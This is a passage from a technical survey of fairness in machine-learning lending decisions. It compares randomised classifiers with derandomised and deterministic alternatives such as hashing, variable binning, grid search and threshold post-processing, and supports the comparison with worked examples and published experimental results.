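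The lender could apply the method to group B, using each band's repayment rate as its score. With 460 loans and a slope of 2, people in the high band would have an 86% chance of a loan, those in the middle band 63% and those in the low band none. About 310 of the borrowers would repay, compared with 316 under the lottery for demographic parity, and about 48 people in the high band would lose loans they were otherwise certain to get. The method suits a lender with a fixed budget and a single ranking. A lender that also wanted equal rates between groups might need a different line for each group, which would make the odds depend on group membership again.

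### Chance as a defence against gaming

Another argument for chance comes from game theory and doesn't depend on scarcity. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always chooses rock soon starts losing, but nobody can outguess a player who chooses at random. Some defenders of random decisions by AI argue that fixed rules have the same weakness once people learn them. If self-driving cars in an unavoidable crash always steered towards a motorcyclist wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive, motorcyclists would have a reason not to wear helmets.

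The same argument can apply when a machine doesn't know who deserves what. Suppose a car must harm either its two passengers or six pedestrians. One side caused the danger, but the car can't tell which. It should avoid harming innocent people. If it harms the passengers with probability 6/8 and the pedestrians with probability 2/8, the expected number of innocent people harmed is 1.5 whichever side was at fault. Always harming the passengers would harm two innocent people if the pedestrians were at fault.

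The lottery protects against an opponent who arranges the worst case, but most accidents and loan applications involve no such opponent. If each side is equally likely to be at fault, always harming the passengers harms one innocent person on average, while the lottery still harms 1.5. Not knowing what people deserve therefore does not by itself make a lottery the best policy.

The argument is stronger where people do adapt to the rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier outperforms the best deterministic one when people game the system. It also finds that the two need similar amounts of data to train, and warns that regulations in some fields may limit the use of chance. Any advantage would shrink if applicants could keep asking for a new draw. A lender that wanted to deter gaming would choose its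 odds for that purpose, so the argument doesn't justify odds chosen to equalise error rates.

### What people think of decisions by lot

The outcry in Brighton shows that people may dislike a lottery even when claims are equal and places are scarce. Saunders suggests that people are uneasy because they want every child to get the same education, rather than an equal chance of a better one.

Machine learning may make people more uneasy about lotteries. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) surveyed people about how to proceed when several models perform equally well but disagree about individuals. Participants chose a more complex model more often than random picking would predict, but they strongly disliked deciding by chance. One possible explanation in the paper is that people are used to ordinary lotteries, but when machine learning is used they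 assume there must be a best allocation to learn. The paper proposes testing whether people would accept chance more readily if they knew that models make mistakes and that there is often no single best one.

People sometimes choose chance when they have to make the decision themselves. Most surveys about moral choices make participants pick one of two options, but *Indecision Modeling* (2020) also let them flip a coin when it asked which of two patients should get a kidney. One interpretation is that those who flipped often thought chance fairer than an arbitrary choice. These participants could compare the patients and decide for themselves that neither had the better claim. A rejected loan applicant usually can't compare the applications, and has to trust the lender that nothing in them separated the winners from the losers.

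## Turning a randomised classifier into a fixed one

A lender that has a randomised classifier but doesn't want to decide by lottery can look for a fixed rule that behaves almost the same way, which is called derandomisation. Cotter and colleagues take "almost the same" to mean that the fixed rule matches the randomised classifier's rates, such as the approval rate or the false positive rate within a group. It can't match each person's odds, since someone with a 44% chance of approval must now get a definite yes or no. If the rates match, the error rate stays the same and the fairness constraints still hold.

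### What a fixed rule can't copy

Take any set of people, such as group B, and let P(x) be the share of them who have the file x. Cotter and colleagues prove that there is some rate on which every fixed rule differs from the randomised classifier by at least:

max over x of P(x) × min{f(x), 1 − f(x)}

The formula multiplies how common a file is by how random the decision on it is. If group B's files contain only the score band, 25% of the group share a file with a 44% chance of a loan, so the minimum error is 0.25 × 0.44, or 11 percentage points. In Agarwal and Deshpande's example with 800 applicants, everyone in group A has the same file and a 50% chance, so the minimum error is 50 points, the largest value the formula can take.

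The result concerns the hardest rate to copy, and other rates may be easier. For example, if the lender approved only group B's low band, it would approve 40% of the group, 6 points below the target of 46%. But it would be lending to the people least likely to repay, and its true and false positive rates would be far from the lottery's.

The formula gives a number close to zero when no file is common, or when the common files already get a near-certain answer. In that case a good copy may exist, but the lender still has to find it.

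### Cutting off at one half

The standard method is to approve every applicant whose chance of approval, f(x), is above 1/2. This would be the most accurate rule if f(x) were the applicant's chance of repaying, but the lender chose f(x) to meet a constraint. When the classifier is a mixture of models, the method is a weighted majority vote among them.

Cotter and colleagues show that thresholding changes any rate by at most the average of min{f(x), 1 − f(x)} over the people concerned, so thresholding works well if the classifier is nearly deterministic. Otherwise it can work badly even if no two people have the same file. For example, if f(x) = 0.51 for everyone, the fixed rule approves everyone, whereas the original refuses 49%.

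In the lending example, thresholding undoes the corrections. Under demographic parity, group B's middle band has a 44% chance of approval, so the fixed rule refuses all 250 people in it and the group's approval rate returns to 35%. Under equalised odds, group A's two lower bands have a one-in-three chance, so the fixed rule refuses everyone in them and the group returns to its strict cut-off.

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* uses a version of this method for decisions with several possible answers, giving each person the most likely answer. Its reward for randomness is small, so its post-processed classifier is already nearly deterministic. For fairness-constrained training, the paper instead fixes the constraint weights at their average over the run and trains one last model. This can fail when models have the same total loss, as Models 1 and 2 do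 at the weight of 0.1 in the earlier three-model case. The last model would then be one of those two, with a gap of 10 points.

### A cut-off computed from the file

Hashing avoids the problem with 0.51 by giving each file its own cut-off. The lender picks a hash function h at random from a suitable family, once, and keeps it. The function turns any file into a whole number from 1 to k, and the lender approves the applicant if:

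f(x) ≥ (2h(x) − 1) / 2k

With k = 1,000, an applicant with a 44% chance gets a loan if the file hashes to 440 or less. The hash family must be pairwise independent, meaning each number is equally likely for every file and one file's number gives no information about another's. About 44% of the files in the middle band then result in a loan, but each file always gets the same answer.

Suppose the lender wants to preserve m rates and accepts a probability δ that the hash function turns out badly. Cotter and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the rates changes by less than:

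1/2k + √( (m/δ) × Σ P(c)² × E[1/2k + f(x)(1 − f(x)) | c] )

The sum runs over clusters c, which are sets of files that share a hash value by design. In the simplest version, each file is its own cluster. The terms with k become negligible when k is large. The rest of the bound again combines how common the files are with how random their answers are, so it shrinks if either decreases.

If the 250 people in group B's middle band all have different files, the bound on the error in the approval rate is 3.5 percentage points at δ = 0.05. The typical error is smaller. Its standard deviation is 0.8 points, the same as if the lender had tossed a coin for each person. If all 250 have the same file, they share a cut-off, so hashing achieves nothing and either all of them get loans or none do.

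### Dividing applicants among the models

Cotter and colleagues propose an alternative for mixtures of models, called variable binning, which assigns each applicant to one model. The lender divides the applicants into clusters and gives everyone a position between 0 and 1 within their cluster. It then adds the same random shift to every position in a cluster and keeps only the fractional part of each result. Each model decides for the applicants whose results fall in its section of the range from 0 to 1, and the length of that section equals the model's probability in the mixture.

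With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the stretches end at 0.5, 0.8 and 1. An applicant at 0.65 in a cluster with a shift of 0.9 moves to 1.55, which wraps around to 0.55. That falls in the second stretch, so the model whose probability is 0.3 decides. This is a practical form of the splicing described earlier, in which the lender uses a detail in the files to divide applicants between Models 1 and 2. The guarantee is the same as for hashing but without the terms in k.

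### How close the copies came

Cotter and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets. Besides COMPAS, Adult and the law students, they used crime rates in US communities, possibly toxic comments from Wikipedia talk pages, and a company's own data on whether two descriptions refer to the same business.

The main task was to train a score whose ROC curve for a protected group matched the curve for everyone. At false positive rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the group's true positive rate had to be within one percentage point of the overall rate. Training produced mixtures of three to five models. The table shows how much each fixed rule's results differed from its mixture's on test data. The number before the brackets is the change in the sum of the four true positive rates, which was the training objective. The number in brackets is the largest change in the gap between the protected group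 and everyone.

| Dataset | Models in the mixture | Thresholding | Hashing | Variable binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and crime | 4 | 0.012 (0.03) | 0.004 (0.01) | 0.000 (0.02) |
| COMPAS | 5 | 0.002 (0.00) | 0.005 (0.03) | 0.002 (0.02) |
| Law students | 5 | 0.099 (0.11) | 0.001 (0.03) | 0.000 (0.02) |
| Adult | 3 | 0.005 (0.03) | 0.002 (0.01) | 0.002 (0.01) |
| Wikipedia comments | 4 | 0.024 (0.03) | 0.004 (0.01) | 0.013 (0.01) |
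| Business descriptions | 3 | 0.014 (0.01) | 0.001 (0.02) | 0.001 (0.01) |

On the law student data, thresholding did worst. The change of 0.099 averages about 2.5 percentage points for each of the four rates, and thresholding moved the gap between groups by 11 points. Hashing and binning barely changed the objective and moved the gap by 3 and 2 points respectively. On COMPAS, however, thresholding matched the randomised classifier most closely.

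Even the better methods often moved the gap by more than the one point the constraint allowed. The table gives only the size of each change, and some changes may have narrowed the gap, so this doesn't show that the fixed rules were less fair than the mixtures.

In another task, the models predicted a number instead of a yes or no, and the protected group's predictions had to be spread over ten ranges in nearly the same proportions as everyone's. Averaging the models' predictions replaced thresholding and changed the squared error on the law students by 0.262, compared with 0.002 for hashing and binning. Binning was less reliable on fairness. On the Wikipedia comments, it moved the group's share in at least one range by 18 points relative to everyone's share, compared with 9 points for averaging and 1 for hashing. This may be partly because the experiments left out binning's random shifts,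 which the proof depends on but Cotter and colleagues found unnecessary.

### Orderliness

Hashing keeps the group rates by treating people inconsistently. Two applicants with the same 44% chance, whose files differ only by a dollar of income, get unrelated cut-offs, so they receive different answers 49% of the time. Cotter and colleagues use "orderliness" to mean how smooth and self-consistent a classifier is. By this loose measure, a randomised classifier is the least orderly, since it can give different answers for the same file. Hashing is more orderly, and thresholding is the most, because it applies one cut-off to everybody.

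The lender can make hashing more orderly by grouping similar files into clusters before hashing, so that they share a cut-off, but this makes the approval rates less accurate. Suppose every applicant has a 44% chance of approval and the clusters are the same size. The approval rate then has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 clusters and 10 points with 25. In the tests, binning generally copied the mixture better than hashing when both had only a few bins, because binning matches the size of each bin to a model's probability.

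Someone also has to decide which files are similar. People on either side of a boundary between clusters may still get opposite answers, so Cotter and colleagues advise using clusters that differ enough to justify this. Clustering also gives some protection against people, such as spammers, who try slightly different versions of a file.

### What hashing does to similar people

In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu work out how much consistency each method gives up. They start from individual fairness, which limits the difference between two people's odds according to the distance d between them, and allow some slack:

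|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ α × d(x, x′) + β

When the lender draws a fixed rule at random from a family of rules, the left side becomes the probability that the two people get different answers. A large β is worse than a large α, because β applies even to people who are almost identical.

They prove that hashing can be almost as unfair as possible. For any number of people, they construct a case in which the randomised classifier meets the condition with α = 1 and β = 0, but hashing breaks it for every pair unless β is close to 1/2. They place everyone very close together and give half the people slightly more than a 50% chance and the rest slightly less. Any two people then get different answers about half the time, as they would if the lender tossed a coin for each person.

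This is a worst case. Two people who each have a 5% chance would get different answers only 9.5% of the time. But a lender most needs a substitute for lotteries with odds near 50%.

A lender can preserve similarity perfectly by drawing one number r uniformly at random between 0 and 1, keeping it permanently, and approving everyone whose approval probability f(x) is at least r. Two people get different decisions only if r falls between their approval probabilities, which happens with probability |f(x) − f(x′)|. No method that keeps each person's approval probability can make different decisions less likely.

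The group rates, however, now depend on a single draw, so either everyone in group B's middle band gets a loan or no one does. The approval rate has a standard deviation of 12.4 percentage points, about 16 times that of hashing when everyone has a different file. A shared threshold therefore suits a lender that wants to treat similar people alike and can tolerate large errors in the group rates, but lenders rarely adopt a randomised classifier for that reason.

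Wu and colleagues combine the two methods by means of locality-sensitive hashing, which puts two people in different buckets with probability equal to the distance between them. The lender then gives each bucket its own pseudo-random cut-off. Close neighbours usually share a bucket, and so a cut-off, while people who are far apart usually don't. If x has the lower odds of the two, and the number of possible cut-offs is large, they get different answers with probability:

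f(x′) − f(x) + 2f(x)(1 − f(x′)) × d(x, x′)

A shared threshold would give the difference in odds. Using separate buckets adds the rest, which is never more than half the distance. The method therefore turns a guarantee of (α, β) into one of (α + 1/2, β + ε), where ε is at most 2/k if there are k possible cut-offs.

How well the method preserves the rates depends on how evenly people are spread over the buckets. The lender also needs a measure of distance for which such a hash exists, and several common ones qualify, but not all. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the lender can choose a distance so that the method also protects fairness between groups.

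### Four applicants

Suppose four people with scores of 600, 605, 655 and 660 have chances of 40%, 44%, 56% and 60%. Let the distance between two people be the gap in their scores divided by 50, capped at 1. The first two people are then at distance 0.1, as are the last two, and every other pair is at distance 1.

With ordinary hashing, each person gets a separate cut-off. If these are 0.71, 0.23, 0.35 and 0.88, the applicants with 605 and 655 get loans, and the strongest applicant doesn't.

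With one shared threshold of 0.71, nobody gets a loan. At 0.23 all four would.

With locality-sensitive hashing, the lender divides the scale into 50-point bands, starting at a random place. If the bands run from 590 to 639 and from 640 to 689, each close pair shares a band. With cut-offs of 0.71 for the lower band and 0.23 for the upper, the lender gives loans to the applicants with 655 and 660.

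The table shows what happens over all possible draws. The expected number of loans is two under every method.

| | Hashing | Locality-sensitive hashing | One shared threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that 600 and 605 get different answers | 48.8% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Chance that 600 gets a loan and 660 doesn't | 16% | 16% | 0% |
| Chance that all four get the same answer | 12% | 40% | 80% |
| Standard deviation of the number of loans | 0.99 | 1.33 | 1.81 |

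Locality-sensitive hashing is much more likely than ordinary hashing to give similar applicants the same decision, but it can still reject an applicant with a score of 660 and accept one with 600. Only the shared threshold guarantees that no one is rejected while someone with worse odds is accepted.

All of this applies before the lender draws a rule. Wu and colleagues also prove that if files can vary continuously and the family contains N rules, at least one of which approves some applicants and rejects others, then β can't be smaller than 1/N. With a single fixed rule, N is 1, so some pairs of applicants must get opposite answers, however similar we require them to be. Wu and colleagues can guarantee only that such pairs are uncommon. In their example with 500 possible cut-offs and a classifier that meets the condition with α = 1 and β = 0, there is at least a 75% chance of drawing a rule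 that gives the same answer to both people in at least 76% of the pairs within a distance of 0.05.

### Files that many people share

More recent theory returns to the obstacle in Cotter and colleagues' lower bound, the common file with an uncertain answer.

In *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024) study classifiers that must have a low error rate in each of several populations, such as demographic groups. Drawing one model from a mixture and using it for everyone can fail badly in this setting. Suppose there are ten populations and ten models, and each model is wrong about everyone in a different population and right about everyone else. Picking a model uniformly at random for each person gives an expected error rate of 10% in every population, but using any single model for everyone gives an error rate of 100% in one of them.

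They prove that finding a good fixed classifier is computationally intractable in general, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory (BPP ≠ NP). The difficulty comes from files whose chance of each outcome differs between populations. If every file has the same chance of each outcome in all populations, an efficient method exists. It gives the majority answer to files with a clear majority in the data, and hashes the rest. When every file records the applicant's group, separate groups never share a file, so this condition holds. However, the method controls errors, not parity. It would not help a lender that needs to approve 44% of the people with a common file, because it could give them all the majority answer.

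Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, study forecasts instead of decisions. They want the forecasts to be multicalibrated, meaning that within each of many groups, they are right on average among people with the same forecast. For an error of ε, the number of examples needed grew roughly as 1/ε³ for the best randomised methods and roughly as 1/ε⁶ for the known fixed ones. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) had left open whether the 1/ε³ rate required randomness.

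Noarov and Roth illustrate the obstacle with two equally common files, a bad one shared by people who never repay and a good one shared by people who always do. A randomised forecaster assigns the bad file 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. It assigns the good file 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. A third of the people with a forecast of 1/3 repay, as do two-thirds of those with a forecast of 2/3, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. If the lender instead fixes one of these two numbers for each file, the calibration error is at least 1/6. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) points out that averaging each file's forecasts is worse, with an error of 4/9.

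Here the remedy is obvious, since the lender has seen both files often enough to forecast repayment rates of 0 and 1. Files of middling frequency are harder. For an error of 1%, ignoring constants, these are files shared by between one person in a million and one in a hundred. The lender cannot safely fix the outcome of the coin toss for files this common, but it has not seen them often enough to estimate their repayment rates accurately.

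Noarov and Roth solve this by using the available data to compute a confidence interval for each file's repayment rate. The randomised forecaster may choose only numbers near that interval, so the more common a file is, the less random its forecast becomes. This keeps the product in the lower bound small. The method then divides the files into cells and fixes one draw for each cell. The resulting forecaster is deterministic and needs no more data than the best randomised one, apart from logarithmic factors.

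Randomness does have an advantage for a weaker goal. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) requires forecasts to be calibrated overall and to have errors that average out within each group. When the list of groups is fairly short, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε^(5/2) for randomised forecasters and 1/ε^(8/3) for deterministic ones. At an error of 1%, a deterministic forecaster needs about twice as much data, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

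More data can't remove the lottery under demographic parity in the same way. A forecast becomes less random as the lender learns more about an applicant, but the 44% chance in group B's middle band comes from the parity constraint, which leaves 110 loans for 250 people. Knowing more precisely that 60% of the band repay doesn't change the number of loans.

### Is a hashed decision better than a coin toss?

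Nathan Srebro, who helped to invent the correction for equalised odds, pointed out to Cotter and colleagues that an arbitrary choice isn't necessarily better than a random one. Cotter and colleagues also note that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust how it works, whatever their own result. In such cases there may be no reason to remove the randomness.

Noarov and Roth observe that if no file ever appears twice, nobody can tell whether the lender tossed its coins at the time or in advance. Before the lender picks its hash function, an applicant in the middle band has the same 44% chance of approval under both arrangements. Afterwards, the middle-band applicants it approves are no more likely to repay than those it rejects. If it is wrong to settle the claims of unequal applicants by lottery, as with group A under equalised odds, it is equally wrong to settle them by hashing.

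A hashed rule is deterministic and gives identical files identical answers, but how much this matters depends on what the lender counts as part of the file. If the lender hashes only the score, all 250 people share a cut-off. If it also hashes the application number, no two files are identical, and the rule works like a separate coin toss for every application.

With a fixed classifier, an applicant who submits the same file again gets the same answer, and an auditor can reproduce any decision exactly. A lender can get the same advantages from a randomised classifier by recording the result of each coin toss under the applicant's name.

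The hashed rule can be worse in other ways. It may settle a person's result years before they apply, which makes it harder to tell an unsuccessful applicant truthfully that they could easily have won. Publishing the function would let applicants look for a winning version of their file before they apply. If each version had a 44% chance of winning, they would need to try only 2.3 on average. Keeping the function secret would prevent applicants from checking their results.

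The guarantees also assume that the lender picks the function at random. A dishonest lender could try many functions and keep the one it likes. For example, about one function in 3,700 will approve all of ten particular people in the middle band, and a computer can find one almost instantly. The resulting rule would pass any test of consistency. To prevent this, the lender would have to commit to a function in advance, using the same kind of public random number that makes an ordinary draw verifiable.

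Hashing also makes a lottery easier to hide. A lender could truthfully tell a refused applicant that its rule always gives the same answer to the same file. To be honest, it would also have to say that 44% of people with that score get a loan, and that nothing about their finances determines which of them do.

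## Methods that give a fixed rule from the start

A lender can choose a method that returns a single model or a set of fixed cut-offs, rather than building a lottery and then removing it. The lender then has no draws to record and no hash function to defend, but it usually has to accept a larger gap between groups, or more errors, than the best randomised rule would give.

### Searching over the penalties

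Agarwal and colleagues designed their reductions method to return a mixture, but they also describe a simpler version, called grid search, for users who prefer one model. It relies on a property of the best mixture: all of its models have the lowest total cost at the same final penalty weights. A lender that knew those weights could train one model with them and stop. Grid search tries many weights instead:

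1. The lender lists possible charges for each approval in group A, including negative ones.
2. For each charge it sets a matching refund in group B, so that the two cancel out when weighted by group size, and trains one model.
3. It measures every model's error rate and gap, and keeps the one with the balance it prefers.

With two groups and demographic parity, a single number describes each trial. If group A makes up 75% of applicants, a penalty of 0.1 per approval in group A requires a bonus of 0.3 per approval in group B.

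Agarwal and colleagues found that grid search sometimes missed the smallest gaps on the training data, but its results on test data were very close to the mixture's. They gave every model the group as an input so that post-processing would have no advantage. Their results therefore don't show how well grid search works when a lender leaves the group out of the inputs.

The number of models the lender has to train grows quickly with the number of groups. For g groups, the lender has to search over g − 1 numbers under demographic parity and 2(g − 1) under equalised odds. With four groups, that means three and six numbers respectively. If the lender tries ten values of each, it has to train 1,000 models under demographic parity and a million under equalised odds.

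For this reason, *Pairwise Fairness for Ordinal Regression* (2021), a paper on predicting ordered categories, uses grid search only with two or three groups. For more groups, it suggests running the full reductions method and keeping the model with the largest weight in the mixture. That shortcut can fail badly. In the earlier three-model case, it would keep Model 1, which has the largest weight (51 of the 100 rounds) but a gap of 10 points.

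Grid search does no better there, because every penalty selects Model 1 or Model 2, however fine the grid is. Real training programs can choose among far more than three models, so it is more likely that one is both accurate and nearly fair.

### Keeping one model from a training run

A lender that has already trained under constraints can keep the best of all the models from the run. Cotter and colleagues compared this with keeping the last model. On test data, the last model was worse in four of their seven experiments and about as good in the other three. In one run on COMPAS, choosing the last model instead of the best raised the test error from 31.1% to 32.3%, while the constraint violation on the training data fell only from 10.8 points to 10.0.

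Keeping the last model is more attractive with gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding small decision trees one at a time to correct the errors so far. The model with 200 trees contains the model with 100, so the lender has only one model to store. *FairGBM* (2022) trains such models under fairness constraints. Its randomised version in effect picks at random how many of the trees to use, and the fixed version uses them all. The fixed version often performs about as well but lacks the randomised version's theoretical guarantees.

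Choosing the best model has a similar drawback. The lender can check whether the model looks fair on the data it has, but the theory does not guarantee that any model in the run is fair.

### Thresholds with a tolerance

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*, by Ruicheng Xian and Han Zhao, presents a method for adjusting a model after training. The lender trains one model to predict repayment and, if it won't know applicants' groups, another to predict group membership. A linear program then calculates how much to add to or subtract from each answer's expected error, given the applicant's likely group. The lender picks the answer with the lowest total.

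For yes-or-no decisions under demographic parity, this means using one threshold per group. If the lender doesn't know the applicant's group, it averages the thresholds, weighted by the probability of each group. Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for group A and 0.4 for group B. An applicant with a 75% chance of belonging to group A then needs a score of 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55.

Xian and Zhao's rule looks deterministic, but it still decides tied cases by lottery. Every time the program runs, it breaks ties by adding a random number, at most about 0.0001 in size, to each answer's expected error. In the lending example, all 240 people in group A's middle band have a score of 0.50. The noise spreads their scores between 0.4999 and 0.5001, so a threshold just below 0.50 can approve a random 58% of them, the share that the best rule for demographic parity requires.

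Under equalised odds, the noise can matter much more, because the formula multiplies it for any group whose decisions have to become less accurate. With the fairness weights that equalise the odds in the lending example, a loan to anyone in group A has a value of exactly zero, so the score has no influence and the noise determines every decision in the group.

Xian and Zhao acknowledge that people with identical files may think it unfair to get different answers. They suggest setting the noise to zero and choosing a tolerance above zero. The tolerance is essential because, without noise, the program settles ties by choosing the answer with the lowest number, which is normally a refusal. In the lending example with no tolerance, the lender would refuse all 1,000 people in group A and approve 600 in group B. If the lender can tolerate a gap of 10 points in true positive rates, it can use the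 looser cut-off in both groups, and no decision depends on chance.

Xian and Zhao left the noise on in their experiments, so it is hard to say how much switching it off hurts performance on real data. In those experiments, their method gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness in most comparisons with other post-processing methods. Methods that train under constraints were sometimes more accurate but usually couldn't make the gap as small.

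The guarantee also depends on how well the lender can predict group membership. If those predictions are right on average among people with the same scores, the correction can meet its tolerance exactly. If not, the gap can exceed the tolerance by as much as the prediction error, as Xian and Zhao measure it. Small tolerances are also riskier for accuracy. With a prediction error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.10, mistakes about group membership can add at most about 18 percentage points to the error rate. At a tolerance of 0.01, that limit rises to 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. In the tests, setting a very low tolerance sometimes narrowed the gap on the data used for fitting but not on new data.

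A lender that later wants to approve fewer people has to repeat the correction, because raising every threshold by the same amount can reopen the gap.

### A guarantee for limited data

Most of these methods promise fairness on average or with unlimited data. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, aim for a stronger promise: with probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap on new applicants is at most α, however the data are distributed. For equal opportunity, the method works as follows:

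1. The lender trains ordinary models on one part of its data.
2. On a separate part, it measures the gap that results from approving everyone whose chance of repaying is above 1/2.
3. It raises a penalty λ from zero, which moves the groups' thresholds apart, until the measured gap is no more than α − ε. Here ε is a safety margin for sampling error.
4. It keeps the smallest penalty that achieves this.

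If the lender knows the applicant's group, the thresholds are:

Group with the higher true positive rate: 1 / (2 − λ/p)

Group with the lower one: 1 / (2 + λ/p)

Here p is the share of all applicants who belong to the group and would repay. In the lending example, p is 0.30 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If group A is ahead, a penalty of 0.05 gives thresholds of 54.5% for group A and 45.5% for group B. The final rule involves no chance, but Hou and Zhang assume that ties have zero probability.

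The margin in the proof is so large that, for a tolerance of 10 points and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 57 million people who would repay in each group. Hou and Zhang say they didn't try to find the tightest margin, and they use a much smaller one in their experiments. Their results are therefore evidence about a practical version of the method that the formal guarantee doesn't cover.

They tested it on the Adult data, with gender as the group. They used 16,000 people for training, 16,000 for setting the penalty and 16,842 for testing. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between men and women, in percentage points, over 100 repetitions.

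| Permitted gap | Group used: average gap | Group used: exceeded in 5% of runs | Group not used: average gap | Group not used: exceeded in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 7.6 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 12.4 | 6.9 | 12.0 |

The average gap is always within the limit, but more than 5% of runs exceed it, so the practical version falls slightly short of the guarantee. Some of the excess may be noise in the test data, which include few women with high incomes. The threshold rule of Zeng and colleagues did worse. When the group was known and the permitted gap was 4 points, its average gap was 5.8 points, and 5% of runs exceeded 11.5 points.

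The fairness constraint reduced accuracy very little here. The error rate was 15.1% with a permitted gap of 4 points and 15.0% with a gap of 10 points, and leaving out group membership made almost no difference.

In a simulation, leaving group membership out of the decision rule raised the error rate substantially. The table shows the error rates of Hou and Zhang's method, trained on 1,000 people and adjusted on another 1,000, and of the best possible fair rule.

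| Permitted gap | Group used: method | Group used: best possible | Group not used: method | Group not used: best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 17.0% | 15.5% | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| 8 points | 18.3% | 16.1% | 31.2% | 26.3% |

Part of the difference has nothing to do with fairness, because group membership also helps to predict the outcome in this simulation, so the effect of tightening the limit is a more informative comparison. For the best possible rule, tightening it from 20 points to 8 adds 0.6 of a point to the error rate if the lender uses the group and 4.6 points if it doesn't. Without the group, the lender has to guess it from the rest of the file, and when the file contains only weak clues, it needs a much larger penalty to close the same gap. A lender that leaves out the group to reduce its legal risk may therefore make many more errors under a tight limit, or almost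 no more, depending on its data.

### Taking the most probable answer

*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* presents a method called OptFair. The post-processing version gives each possible answer a value, then a probability proportional to exp(value/τ), where τ sets the reward for randomness. The experiments use a τ of 0.02 or 0.05.

If the values of two answers differ by 0.1, the rule picks the better one with probability 99.3% when τ is 0.02 and 88% when τ is 0.05. If the values differ by only 0.01, the probability is 62% even when τ is 0.02. So the rule is nearly deterministic for most people only if few of them have answers with close values.

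The paper compares two fixed versions of its method with the randomised originals. One version always gives the most probable answer, and the other is a final model trained at the average penalty weights. The comparison uses demographic parity with a permitted gap of 0.1 percentage points. Each cell shows the randomised result followed by the fixed one, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Training: accuracy (%) | Training: gap (points) | Post-processing: accuracy (%) | Post-processing: gap (points) |
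|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, two income levels | 82.82 → 82.74 | 0.46 → 0.42 | 83.16 → 83.25 | 0.54 → 0.65 |
| Brazilian exam scores, five levels | 29.58 → 29.45 | 1.87 → 2.93 | 27.52 → 27.65 | 0.57 → 0.74 |
| US census, five income levels | 46.99 → 47.13 | 2.59 → 3.32 | 44.31 → 44.42 | 5.53 → 5.86 |
| Photos of faces, four categories | 71.51 → 72.41 | 1.60 → 1.69 | 73.83 → 73.96 | 1.71 → 1.83 |

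Taking the most probable answer makes the post-processed rule about 0.1 points more accurate and widens the gap by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The effect of training one more model is less predictable, and on the exam scores it widens the gap by about a point.

None of the sixteen results is within the permitted 0.1 points. On the census data, post-processing misses that limit by more than 5 points either way. Most of the remaining gap must therefore come from errors in the underlying predictions and differences between the training and test data, and very little from the lack of a lottery.

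OptFair can handle more groups than grid search, but its results get worse as the number of groups grows. Another test on the photos used equalised odds with a permitted gap of 5 points. With two groups and four categories, post-processing cut the gap from 14.6 points to 5.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. With eight groups and sixteen categories, it cut the gap from 71.4 points to 26.0 and lowered accuracy by 9.9 points.

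### Changing borderline decisions

In 2012, Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang proposed a simpler rule called reject-option classification. The lender marks out a band of uncertain scores around its usual cut-off. Within the band, it approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone from the other group. It applies the usual cut-off to everyone else, so every applicant gets a decision, despite the method's name.

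If the usual threshold is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, this is the same as using a threshold of 0.6 for one group and 0.4 for the other. When the groups are the same size and no scores are tied, the best rule for demographic parity also moves the two thresholds by equal amounts, so a band of the right width reproduces it. When one group is three times as large as the other, the best rule moves the smaller group's threshold three times as far, so a symmetrical band makes more errors than necessary.

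When scores are coarse, this adjustment can reverse the gap between groups instead of closing it. Suppose a bad loan costs the lender twice as much as turning away a good borrower, so it lends only if the chance of repayment is above 2/3. It then approves only the high band in each group, which is 46% of group A and 35% of group B. The range within 10 percentage points of 2/3 contains group B's high and middle bands and nobody from group A. The lender would approve both bands, raising group B's approval rate to 60%. The gap would change from 11 points in favour of group A to 14 points in favour of group B.

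A related method by Kamiran and Toon Calders changes the recorded outcomes of training examples near the boundary and then trains a new model. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, another method often did better than this one on either accuracy or fairness and at least as well on the other.

### Asking for more information

The lender could instead send borderline cases to a person, or ask those applicants for more documents. This helps only if it adds information that the score left out. Group B's middle band has 250 people, of whom 150 would repay. If the lender has 110 loans for them, a lottery would give about 66 of the loans to people who would repay. Bank statements that identified the good borrowers perfectly would raise that number to 110. If the statements contained nothing new, the number would stay at about 66, and the lender would have inconvenienced 250 people.

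Noriega-Campero and colleagues object to randomising because it wastes information. They propose collecting more information about the groups or individuals whose outcomes are harder to predict. On real datasets, this approach could equalise both error rates and substantially outperform randomised classifiers. It makes predictions more accurate for the worse-predicted group, whereas the usual correction makes them less accurate for the better-predicted group. The comparison with randomised classifiers isn't quite equal, because the lender has to pay for the extra information.

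Leaving the hard cases to someone else doesn't in itself make decisions fairer. In 2020, Erik Jones and colleagues studied models that make no prediction when their confidence is low, on five datasets of images and text. Average accuracy on the remaining cases often rose, but gaps in accuracy between groups could widen, and accuracy fell for some groups.

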